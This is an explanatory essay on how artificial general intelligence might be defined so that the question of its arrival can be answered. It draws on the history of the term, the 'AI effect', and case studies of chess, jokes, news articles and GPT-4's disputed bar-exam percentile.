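# Defining intelligence so that "Has AGI arrived?" can be answered

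## What the question asks and what would make it answerable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence, usually judged by comparison with people. In September 2026, senior figures at the AI company OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, citing OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Others looked at the same model and disagreed.

People disagree about both what Astra can do and what "AGI" means. George Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Two people can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some governments' strategies and policies refer to AGI, and in Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,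 Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that differing definitions could change how those policies apply.

### Intelligence, general intelligence and the name AGI

Intelligence in the everyday sense is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, and nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists observe performance, such as a set of answers or the time someone spends on a puzzle. The unobserved property is called a construct, and the performance used as evidence for it is called an indicator. Psychologists proposed the construct of general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many researchers attribute this pattern to a single underlying factor, the "g factor", and the computer scientist Pei Wang, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the concept of AGI to it.

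The construct has critics. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that IQ tests capture the values and conditions of the culture that produces them. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan does not conclude that they are more intelligent than the adults of that time. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, asking whether a machine has general intelligence means asking about something that nobody has. A task-based definition of AGI could avoid her objection, since a machine may be able to do many tasks whether or not a single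 factor underlies them.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The term "artificial general intelligence" came later, in a 1997 paper on arms races. In that paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) used it for machines that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human intelligence in nearly every part of industrial or military work. They need not be conscious or resemble the brain. Gubrud was concerned with whether machines could replace people in jobs from managing a mine to planning a battle. He also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. A machine that reasoned as well as a person would never tire, would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation, and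 could be copied without another twenty years of schooling, so reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it.

The same term came up again around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book on machines with broad abilities. His working title was "Real AI", but he thought this too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he did not much love the phrase but soon preferred it to the other options. He learned only later that Gubrud had already used it.

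Goertzel's circle wanted a term that researchers could rally around, which did not require an exact definition, and the term was not given one. Mitchell recalls that some researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines in favor of single tasks such as chess, at which IBM's Deep Blue had just beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was also "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else's work was frivolous, although some of that narrow work later helped the whole field. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) reviewed several approaches to defining the concept, including mathematical, engineering and biological ones. The pioneers also attached little importance to matching human ability, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level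 is an arbitrary point."

Businesses then took up the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, an undated sheet from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists this alongside definitions based on economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent world economic growth. Over time, the range of tasks shrank. AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including repairing cars, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, an article from early 2025. When robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed this to what a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable part of that. (The article says the term was coined in the mid-20th century, but that date fits the goal better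 than the term itself.) Meanwhile, the standard of performance rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability, or something like consciousness.

### Generality and level

These two changes concern different quantities. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. In Musser's comparison, the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived, arguing that the models of the day could do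 things nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who defines AGI as superhuman ability at every kind of task could accept everything they said about those models and still reject the announcement.

A definition of AGI has to fix both quantities, because nobody can count the tasks that a system can do without first deciding how well it must do them. Take an invented system that attempts ten kinds of task. At eight of them it does better than half of all adults, and at three it does better than nine adults in ten. Such a system is fairly general if the bar stands at the middle of the population and rather narrow if the bar stands near the top. Written out in full, a definition by performance has four blanks to fill:

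> A system is AGI if it reaches level *L*, relative to a group of people *C*, on at least a share *k* of the tasks in a set *T*.

The group *C* is the comparator, which could be average adults, experts, or the best in each field. The threshold, the level of ability at which a system counts as AGI, depends on *k* and *L* together. Changing any blank can turn a yes into a no, and changing the comparator alone is often enough. For example, someone who runs a mile in four and a half minutes is faster than nearly every adult but would come last in an Olympic final.

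The share *k* matters most for a system that is very good at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. Science News gave the standard example at the time, models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". If *T* includes letter-counting, that one failure disqualifies a system when *k* is 100 percent but may not when *k* is 90 percent.

### Four conditions for a yes or no

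A yes-or-no question about whether something has met a criterion is answerable, in the sense that people can reach an answer and keep it, under four conditions:

- The criterion is exact enough.
- Evidence could show that the case meets it.
- The criterion stays the same while the evidence comes in.
- The parties accept who applies it.

The following sections test each definition of AGI against these four conditions. "Has this runner broken four minutes for the mile?" meets all of them, but "Has AGI arrived?" can fail them all.

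Roger Bannister ran a mile at Oxford on 6 May 1954 in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. "Did he run a mile in under four minutes?" can be answered because a mile is 1,760 yards and four minutes is 240 seconds, whereas "Is he a fast runner?" sets no distance or time. The criterion need only be as exact as the case requires. A watch that reads tenths of a second is good enough for 3:59.4 but would not be for 3:59.98. In OpenAI's charter, "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. More careful schemes also leave terms undefined. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade systems by level and to separate narrow systems from general ones, but Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmark.

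Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and its researchers checked, cites these figures and concludes that AGI is a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. It also finds that people with similar training who look at the same data often disagree even under one definition, so an exact criterion would remove only some of the dispute.

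Even an exact claim can be impossible to verify without evidence. If a runner claims to have broken four minutes for the mile alone, on an unmeasured road and without a watch, the claim is exact and may be true, but nobody can check it. Evidence about AGI is plentiful, but most of it consists of indicators. A time over a measured mile directly measures what is in question, while an exam score is only an indicator of a broader ability. Mitchell objects to giving machines standardized tests written for people because the score cannot distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly, so a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. Fluency, on the other hand, is better evidence of general ability in a model than in a person if Agüera y Arcas is right. He told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and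 reasoning, and that mastery of language opens up everything else, whereas people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics.

Defining AGI as performance on stated tasks avoids the trouble with constructs. That trouble is worst for definitions that include consciousness, since researchers have no agreed test for it. The profit definition on METR's sheet is at the other extreme, because an accountant could verify $100 billion in profits. But that figure would reflect a company's sales more than its product's intelligence, so people could answer the question under this definition and still not learn what they meant to ask.

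The mile also shows why the criterion has to stay fixed. Bannister ran behind two pacemakers. If the rules had already excluded paced runs, the answer would have been no, but if officials had added the exclusion after seeing his time, people would have argued about the rule instead of the run. In AI, the criterion has changed after the fact more than once. Musser describes a field that redrew the line between machine and human after chess, Go and chatbots to keep the two apart. This is an instance of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. He adds that the leading AI companies now want to erase the line. Definitions of AGI became easier to meet as they dropped physical tasks and harder to meet as they shifted toward superintelligence, so a system with the same abilities could have qualified in one year and failed in another.

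The question also needs a judge whom both sides accept. Bannister's time stood because official timekeepers took it, and the same time from his coach alone would not have settled the matter. AGI has no official judges. OpenAI built Astra and also made claims about it. Companies have been involved in the tests as well. According to Science News, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while developing its o3 model. That doesn't make o3's score wrong, but it gives doubters a reason to reject it. The doubters have no more authority than the companies. Goertzel, who put the term AGI on the cover of a book, has used Astra and told Musser that it lacks a creative spark, but OpenAI is not obliged to accept his verdict. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that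 he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived.

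## Jokes, articles and bar exams: how abilities stopped counting

Several people have described the AI effect, in which an ability stops counting as intelligence after machines acquire it, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

Around 1970, Larry Tesler, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, coined a slogan that most people know as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Many take it from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Tesler corrected this in *CV*, a page on his website, to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

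The popular version of Tesler's remark is about what people call AI. Software that reads handwriting was called AI while researchers struggled with it and ordinary computing once people could buy it, and nobody had to change their view of the mind. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. He was describing a habit, and his version would exclude intelligent machines from the start if it were used as a definition.

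Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI who described the same pattern in her book *Machines Who Think*, also connected it with people's self-image. She wrote on the website Edge that the central issue was "the social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking'". She associated the question of whether machines can think with a generation of Western intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence. In her view, that generation had grown old and the answer had become "Of course".

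Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, gave a different cause in a remark quoted by Prospect magazine: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky observed that most people accept that computers do things a person would have to think to do. To reconcile this with their belief that computers cannot think, they call the performance a superficial imitation.

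Even the engineers who build large language models cannot trace in detail how one arrives at a particular sentence. If Brooks is right, that should make the magic last longer than it did for earlier programs, but if Tesler is right, people will discount what the models do anyway.

### Chess

In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could do so would have general intelligence, he wrote, and might be bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage when IBM's Deep Blue proved it wrong. Hofstadter had treated winning at chess as a very strong indicator of general intelligence because he thought nothing narrower could produce it.

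In February 1996 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov recalled a pawn sacrifice in that game as "a wonderful and extremely human move" that he had thought no computer would make. Hofstadter, by contrast, told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." (The Spokesman-Review also ran the report, as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.) He said a chess player can bypass deep thinking, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings. He now ranked chess below music and writing, which in his view require a soul.

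Others quoted in the report disagreed with him and with each other. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, was willing to say that Deep Blue was thinking, because it recognized useless moves and discarded them. The philosopher John Searle compared the machine to his pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested playing Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

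All of them spoke more than a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the rematch of May 1997. After that match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that the machine was too narrow to be intelligent. It could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of positions. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as the operations of a single neuron are not intelligent. A grandmaster's play seems insightful partly because the grandmaster is unaware of most of the processing behind it. McDermott used the same comparison as Hofstadter to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an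 airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

Hofstadter had good reason to change his mind about part of this. He had predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat the best players, and Deep Blue refuted the prediction. As Davis pointed out, the program could not answer "What is checkmate?" Since it showed no other sign of general intelligence, it was far more plausible that chess was a poor indicator than that the machine was generally intelligent. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* made the point with calculators. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but they learned from calculators that a thing without a mind can do it too.

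Deep Blue's victory supports the claim that chess does not require general intelligence much better than it supports the stronger claim that chess does not require thought. McDermott called the machine "a little bit" intelligent.

### Jokes

Minsky's best-known prediction comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, fight and "tell a joke". Many of the other researchers Darrach asked thought this timetable too optimistic and suggested 15 years instead.

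Telling a joke was only one item on Minsky's list, and he compared machines with the average person. Later researchers made a stronger claim by calling humor "AI-complete", meaning roughly that a machine could master it only by solving the rest of AI as well. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, repeated that description and then examined what ChatGPT could do.

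In early 2023, researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model. They used ten wordings of the request and opened a new conversation each time. After they merged duplicates and rewordings, 25 jokes accounted for about 90 percent of the total, and the four most common made up almost half. The most common, which appeared 140 times, was about a scarecrow who wins an award because he is outstanding in his field. All 25 were existing jokes that can be found with an ordinary web search. About half of the other 99 distinct jokes were modifications of the common ones, and some of these no longer worked. In one, a man puts his money in a blender to make time fly, which makes sense only if he puts in his watch.

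ChatGPT also explained real jokes accurately but invented explanations for jokes that had no point. Jentzsch and Kersting, who were interested in whether it could make up new jokes, concluded that it had not solved computational humor. It had still met the wording of Minsky's prediction, because it could tell a joke, and most people who tell jokes are repeating ones they have heard.

Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, tested that, again with ChatGPT 3.5. They gave nine prompts to 123 American online workers and discarded the answers of 18 who admitted to copying. The prompts asked for a funny expansion of an acronym such as "C.O.W.", a funny way to fill in a blank, or a witty insult, for instance about a friend's terrible singing. The remaining 105 people wrote one answer per prompt, and ChatGPT wrote twenty per prompt. A separate group of 200 people then rated a random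 selection of the answers on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which came from a machine.

Raters gave ChatGPT's answers an average score of 2.63 and the human answers 2.20. ChatGPT did better than 63 percent of the human writers at filling in blanks, 73 percent at acronyms and 87 percent at insults, and about 70 percent of the raters preferred its answers overall. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so the raters found neither set of answers very funny. The human writers were ordinary people paid $2.58 for nine jokes.

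In a second study, Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT with professionals. They showed it 50 headlines from the satirical publication The Onion and asked for 20 more in the same style. Again without knowing the source, 217 students rated ChatGPT's headlines at least as funny as the published ones. However, ChatGPT had the professionals' work to imitate, and headlines are very short.

GPT-3.5 did much worse in longer writing. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared stories by people and by 12 language models, and the models scored lowest on humor. They averaged 3.4, with 6.5 for the best model and 3.3 for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Even with only ten humor ratings per model, the weaker models were significantly less funny than both the human writers and the leading models. The researchers suggested that a grasp of humor might emerge as models grow larger.

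*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel et al., 2023) tested whether models understand jokes, using the New Yorker's weekly contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. The best model that worked from the image itself was about 30 percentage points less accurate than people at picking the caption that belonged to a given cartoon. When GPT-4 and human writers each explained why a caption was funny, judges preferred the human explanation in more than two thirds of cases.

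These results do not conflict if "humor" covers more than one ability. GPT-3.5 could retell old jokes and write short new ones that strangers rated above those of their peers, but it was poor at staying funny for a whole story. These models are all several generations old, so the studies cannot show how funny 2026 systems are. But they show that a machine could write a passable joke before the rest of AI was solved, which is evidence against the idea that writing such jokes is AI-complete.

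Some researchers meanwhile saw the human advantage in something harder to test. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), researchers found that models struggled to write humor but did better than crowd workers at editing a satirical headline until it was no longer funny. They hypothesized that the usual training rewards probable words, which makes a model suited to removing a surprising twist but leaves it without the "creative spark" needed to write jokes. Goertzel used the same phrase in 2026 for what GPT-6 Astra lacks.

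Human judges are also inconsistent. When the same researchers showed new annotators tweets that earlier annotators had labeled humorous, the new group found only 48 percent of them funny, along with 16 percent of the tweets labeled not humorous. An ability that people recognize so inconsistently is a poor threshold, because different judges could reach different verdicts on the same machine.

### Articles

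In 1996, Hofstadter downgraded chess as a sign of intelligence and replaced it with writing. He said that if a computer ever created music or literature at an artistic level, he would feel that this was "a terrible thing". A short news article is far from literature, but it requires grammatical, connected prose on a particular subject, and for a long time readers could assume that a person had written it.

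In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested that assumption in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news website and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 people per model then judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. They were right 86 percent of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, but only 52 percent of the time about articles from the largest version of GPT-3. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

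The test measured whether people could detect that a machine had written the articles, not whether the articles were true or worth reading. GPT-3 could not investigate the events it wrote about. A made-up quotation would count against a journalist but might help a machine pass if it sounded natural. GPT-3 therefore showed that it could produce the form of a news article, which is only part of a journalist's work.

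In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the quality of human and AI writing. Writers with graduate training in creative writing produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which.

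The result depended on how the researchers prepared the models. When they gave the models only instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and lower numbers favor the human writers. Lay readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and from 0.16 to 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The extra training had removed habits, such as a high density of clichés, that made the earlier passages sound machine-written.

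This study comes closer to what Hofstadter was talking about, since the model was compared with trained writers and the judges included experts. But the task was only a 450-word exercise in someone else's style. The model needed a real author's life's work to imitate, and the study doesn't show that it could have invented such a style or sustained a novel. The human writers were imitating too, though, so the comparison was fair for this task.

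*Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a late 2025 Scientific American article by the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard, describes how far the standard for AGI had risen. Béchard wrote, with some irony, that a machine now had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, make fortunes in the stock market and write prizewinning fiction to count as AGI. Very few people can do any of these. In this version, the standard for writing has risen from text that an ordinary reader would accept as human to a level that nearly every human writer fails to reach.

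### Bar exams

In the United States, most people who want to practice law must pass a bar exam. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple-choice questions and half essays and other written tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the GPT-4 figure.

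Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, tried to find out where the figure came from. The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave sources for its percentiles on the other exams but not for this one. The researchers who had run the simulation mentioned in a footnote to an early draft that a percentile chart would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The chart that fits this claim covers people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

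Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat takers score lower on average. On a July chart from Illinois, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers and with people who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, mostly repeating the exam | 90th | 95th | 69th |
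| All July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, with 158 points from multiple choice and 140 from the written half. Martínez estimated the last two rows from a bell curve, using the average first-time score of 287.6 and a spread he worked out from the share of first-time takers who pass in New York. GPT-4 scored about 10 points above that average, which on this curve puts it ahead of 62 percent of first-time takers.

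Most states that use the exam require 270 points to pass. GPT-4's 62nd percentile among first-time takers and an average score of 287.6 imply that about 30 percent of first-time takers score below 270. Removing them leaves 70 out of every 100, of whom 32, or about 46 percent, scored below GPT-4. The model's percentile is lower in this row only because the row excludes people who failed.

The right row depends on the claim. New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reported that Martínez considered first-time takers the most accurate comparison in general, and people who passed the exam the right group for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The researchers behind the original result rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His estimates rest on assumptions, including that scores follow a bell curve and that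 first-time takers' scores vary as much as those of everyone who sits the exam in July. But switching from the February chart to the July chart requires neither assumption, and that alone lowers the result by more than 20 percentile points.

Martínez's analysis does little to undermine the claim that GPT-4 passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the written half. GPT-4 scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed 112 on the written half to reach 270, a passing score in most states. Graders could have taken off another 28 points and it would still have reached that score. Unlike a percentile, a pass mark does not depend on who else took the exam.

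GPT-4's results on the bar exam were also uneven. Compared with people who passed, it scored well above the middle on multiple choice but in the bottom fifth on writing. OpenAI's own figures also show a weak result on a high school literature exam that involves essays, where GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentile. Practicing lawyers write a great deal and rarely answer multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4 did worst on the part of the bar exam closest to their work. An exam written for people can mislead about a machine in other ways too, since people take this one from memory while a model has been trained on a vast amount of text.

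Later tests used legal tasks directly. In early 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI products with practicing lawyers. The best products did better than the lawyers at summarizing documents and answering questions about them, but the lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract). Whether AI can do legal work therefore depends on the task, and the 2025 results may no longer hold.

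### Demoted, overstated or narrower than assumed

People often describe all of these cases as moving the goalposts, but that phrase covers three different events. They call for different corrections.

An ability is demoted when people change their standard and stop accepting it as a sign of intelligence, even though the machine really has it. Hofstadter's reversal on chess is the clearest example because he had published his standard 17 years earlier, so anyone can compare the two statements. The shift from demanding a joke to demanding a creative spark looks similar, but it is harder to establish because different people made the two demands.

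People can reject an overstated result without changing their standard. Someone who thought in 2023 that a top-decile bar exam score would be impressive could still think so after reading Martínez, and conclude that GPT-4 had not achieved one. It would be unfair to accuse that person of the AI effect.

An ability can also prove narrower than people assumed. In humans, related skills usually occur together. A person who plays grandmaster chess can explain checkmate, and one who writes a convincing news report has normally found something out. People therefore treat one skill as evidence of the others, but a machine can have one without the rest. If people wrongly infer a wider ability from a machine's performance, they can correct that inference without changing the definition of intelligence.

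An ability can stop counting for several reasons at once. The percentile OpenAI reported for the bar exam was too high for most purposes, and the exam also tested less of a lawyer's work than the headlines implied. People can accept both corrections and still think as highly of passing the exam as they did before.

A few famous reversals are not enough to show that the public's standards have shifted. Béchard reports a friend's claim that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence, and perhaps superhuman. The claim is plausible, but no one can test it now, and those people might have changed their minds after a week of use. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Béchard notes that this barely made the news. The test may have lost its standing, or people may just have no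 longer been surprised after more than two years of talking to chatbots.

An experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin comes closer to Tesler's explanation. In *The AI Effect* (2023), they had people read about advances in AI and then rate how essential various attributes are to being human. Compared with people who had not read about AI, these readers gave more weight to attributes they saw as distinctively human. This supports the idea that people respond to capable machines by changing how they see themselves. But the participants were rating what is essential to being human, and someone could decide that morality matters more to humanity than logic and still count logic as intelligence. A direct test would ask comparable groups of people, before and after a machine acquires an ability, whether that ability requires intelligence.

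## Whether a rising threshold makes AGI unachievable by definition

Some writers conclude from the AI effect that AGI will never arrive. Like Tesler, Rzeszucinski thinks people want to feel special and so play down any ability that animals or machines turn out to share. In *We Will Never Achieve AGI*, he says technological limits will not be the reason AGI never arrives.

Rzeszucinski is describing human psychology, and he also makes the weaker prediction that people will probably never agree about AGI. A stronger version of the argument treats the matter as one of logic:

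1. An ability counts as a mark of intelligence only while no machine has it.
2. A system is AGI only if it has every mark of intelligence.
3. Therefore, no machine can be AGI.

On this argument, an ability stops counting as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it, so no machine ever has any of the marks. If the argument works, we can rule out AGI without testing any machine.

### Ten abilities

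Suppose there are at first exactly ten marks of intelligence: arithmetic, chess, translation, recognizing faces, telling jokes, writing articles, passing a bar exam, driving in city traffic, proving new theorems and running a company. Machines acquire one a year, in that order, beginning with a pocket calculator that does arithmetic.

| Year | Abilities some machine has | Marks left | Is the best machine AGI? | Is the calculator AGI? |
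|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | No | No |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In year 9, only running a company still counts. The best machine can do the other nine things but not that one, so it is not AGI. The calculator cannot run a company either, and the rule provides no way to rank the better machine as closer to AGI. In year 10 a machine runs a company, so that ability stops counting too, and the list of required abilities is empty. Every system then qualifies as AGI, including the calculator, because there is no required ability that it lacks.

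The argument's conclusion therefore follows only if at least one mark is always left, which assumes that machines will always lack some human ability. That may be true, but it is a claim about machines and needs evidence.

The example also shows that the rule is defective as a definition, not merely strict. A strict definition might require all ten abilities at the level of the best people in the world. Hardly anything would meet it, but it would still separate the systems that did from the rest. Under the rising rule, every machine fails until the list is empty, and then every machine passes. Ten machines with one ability each could empty the list, so all machines could pass without any of them being general.

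The rule also makes AGI unachievable only if people stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence as soon as a machine acquires it. Suppose they revised the list once a year, and a machine acquired the last three abilities together in March. It would then have every ability on the list and would count as AGI until the next revision. Real opinions change slowly and unevenly, so even people who keep revising the list this way could one day face a machine that met their current standard.

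Turing (1950), the paper that proposed what became the Turing test, describes a similar process by comparing the mind to an onion. When people can explain an operation of the mind mechanically, they decide that it is not the real mind and strip it off like a skin, then find another skin underneath. Turing asked whether they would ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing in it. In the second case, he wrote, "the whole mind is mechanical". On that view, people who cross off all ten abilities should conclude that they were wrong to do so, not that a calculator is intelligent. Turing did not think he had proved this, and he called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

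### When a bar can recede forever

A machine can sometimes reach a threshold that keeps rising. Suppose people could measure general ability on a single scale with no top, and the best machine starts at 50 and gains 10 points a year. It would never reach a threshold that always stands 10 points above it, but in five years it would reach one that starts at 80 and rises by 4 points a year.

| Year | Best machine | Bar 10 points above the best machine | Bar rising 4 points a year |
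|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 84 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 88 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 96 |
| 5 | 100 | 110 | 100 |

The machine never reaches the bar 10 points above its score, even at a score of 1,000, because every gain raises the bar by the same amount. It does reach each year's bar one year later, so someone who kept the year 0 bar would say in year 1 that AGI had arrived.

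The slower bar starts higher, at 80 instead of 60, but the machine closes 6 points of the 30-point gap every year and reaches it in year 5. In general, if the gap is *d*, the machine gains *g* points a year and the bar rises by *r* points a year, the machine reaches the bar after *d* / (*g* − *r*) years, provided that *g* is larger than *r*. To show that machines cannot meet the standard for AGI, people who complain that it keeps rising would therefore also have to show that it rises at least as fast as the machines improve.

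A machine can also fail to reach a fixed threshold. If its yearly gains halved each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, its score would never pass 70, so it would never reach a threshold of 80. It would fall short because its progress slowed, not because of how AGI was defined.

A definition can also use a fixed, finite list. A machine that has four of the ten abilities and gains one a year will have all ten in six years. Abilities stay on this list after machines acquire them, so the calculator still fails, with one out of ten. The machine can complete the list as long as every item is possible for a machine.

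The Lovelace Test may be impossible to pass even though its threshold never rises. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed it in 2001 and named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat and its designer cannot explain how it did so. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. That is a large assumption for today's language models, whose workings even their engineers cannot fully trace.

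### Lists that stay open

People can keep adding to a list of abilities by redescribing one in more demanding terms. "Tells a joke" can become "makes up a new joke", then "stays funny for a whole story", then "jokes from its own experience". Riedl built this kind of escalation into his replacement for the Lovelace Test. An evaluator asks for a story, or some other work, that meets one condition, then asks for one that meets two, and so on until the machine fails. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes requests that would be unrealistic for an average person, so the evaluator cannot demand a masterpiece. The average number of rounds a machine passes is useful for comparing machines, but Riedl acknowledges that his test has no threshold at which anyone could declare a machine intelligent.

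Human abilities may also be open-ended. An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet defends the claim that AGI is impossible and objects to definitions based on what people *can* do. It argues that in practice these definitions refer to what educated information workers do now, which is a very poor picture of what people *could* do. If a definition has to include things that nobody has tried yet, nobody can list all the abilities it covers.

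An endless list may still be reachable. There are infinitely many addition problems, but a child who has learned to carry digits can do any of them with enough paper and time. A sufficiently general machine might likewise meet each new description as it came. No finite number of tests could prove that it would meet them all, so an endless list makes AGI impossible to confirm fully, but not necessarily impossible to build. The list becomes unreachable, like the bar set 10 points above the best machine, if people choose each new item because machines fail at it and can always find another. Nobody knows whether they always will. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs puzzles easy for people and hard for machines, treats running out of such puzzles as the sign of AGI.

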